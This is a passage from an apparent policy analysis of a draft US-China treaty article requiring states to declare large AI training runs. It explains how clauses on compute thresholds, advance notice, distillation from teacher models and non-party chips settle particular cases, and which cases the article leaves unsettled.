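| "conduct, permit or assist" | A state that lends chips or engineers is covered along with the one that runs the training. |
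| "exceeds, or will exceed" | The duty continues after a model has passed the threshold. |
| "30 days in advance" | 10,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so notice given at the start of a run could leave little time to install sensors. |
| "on any chips and under any name" | This covers chips just outside the annex and training labelled as evaluation. |
| "material from which anyone chooses training data" | Discarded attempts count, as do old test results that a developer later trains on. |
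| "by anyone" and "its ancestors" | Successive runs add up even if different companies perform them. |
| "outputs obtained for training" | A student's total includes its teacher's compute, but ordinary web text does not make every model an ancestor. |
| "responsible for the whole total" | Each state in a shared run must declare it, so neither can wait for the other. |
| "in any State" and "where the technical body has no access" | A company cannot avoid the duty by renting chips in a non-party. |
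| "less than 10^23 FLOP" | The hospital is exempt. The amount covers all of a developer's work on the model, so splitting that work into small runs gains nothing. |
| "one narrow task" | The weather service declares its model but avoids the full burden of monitoring. |
| "up to 5%" and "twice a year" | The 2% overrun is excused without an inquiry into intent, and repeated overruns are not. |
| "Annex A" and "Annex B" | The parties can respond to better algorithms without renegotiating the article. |

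### Cases that the article does not settle

Paragraph 9 only partly covers the case of the better algorithm. The dates in Annex A rest on a forecast of how fast algorithms will improve, and the forecast may be wrong. Annex B depends on what the developer expects, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If a model turns out stronger than its developer expected, the developer has not broken the article, but the other party still had no warning. The parties could make developers liable for such surprises, but that would not give anyone earlier notice of them.

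The article also leaves a non-party free to train with its own companies and chips. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so no clause agreed between the United States and China can require a third country to declare anything. The two countries can offer it access to chips or threaten to withhold them, as the MIRI draft does, but whether that works depends on how badly the third country wants the chips.

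Even if everyone is honest, it can be unclear which models' outputs a student model was trained on. Suppose a developer buys a collection of solved problems from a data broker, who will not disclose which model wrote them. The article counts the teacher model's compute if somebody obtained its outputs for training, but the developer may be unable to identify the teacher. The treaty could presume that unlabelled data came from a model trained with a large amount of compute. Developers would then have to prove that ordinary text had no AI author, which is often impossible.

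A secret run in an undeclared building breaks paragraph 2 on any reading, and stricter wording would not make it easier to find. The parties could specify how large a hidden run their monitoring must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Tests can inform those figures, but governments have to choose them, as they did with the number of inspections in 1963.
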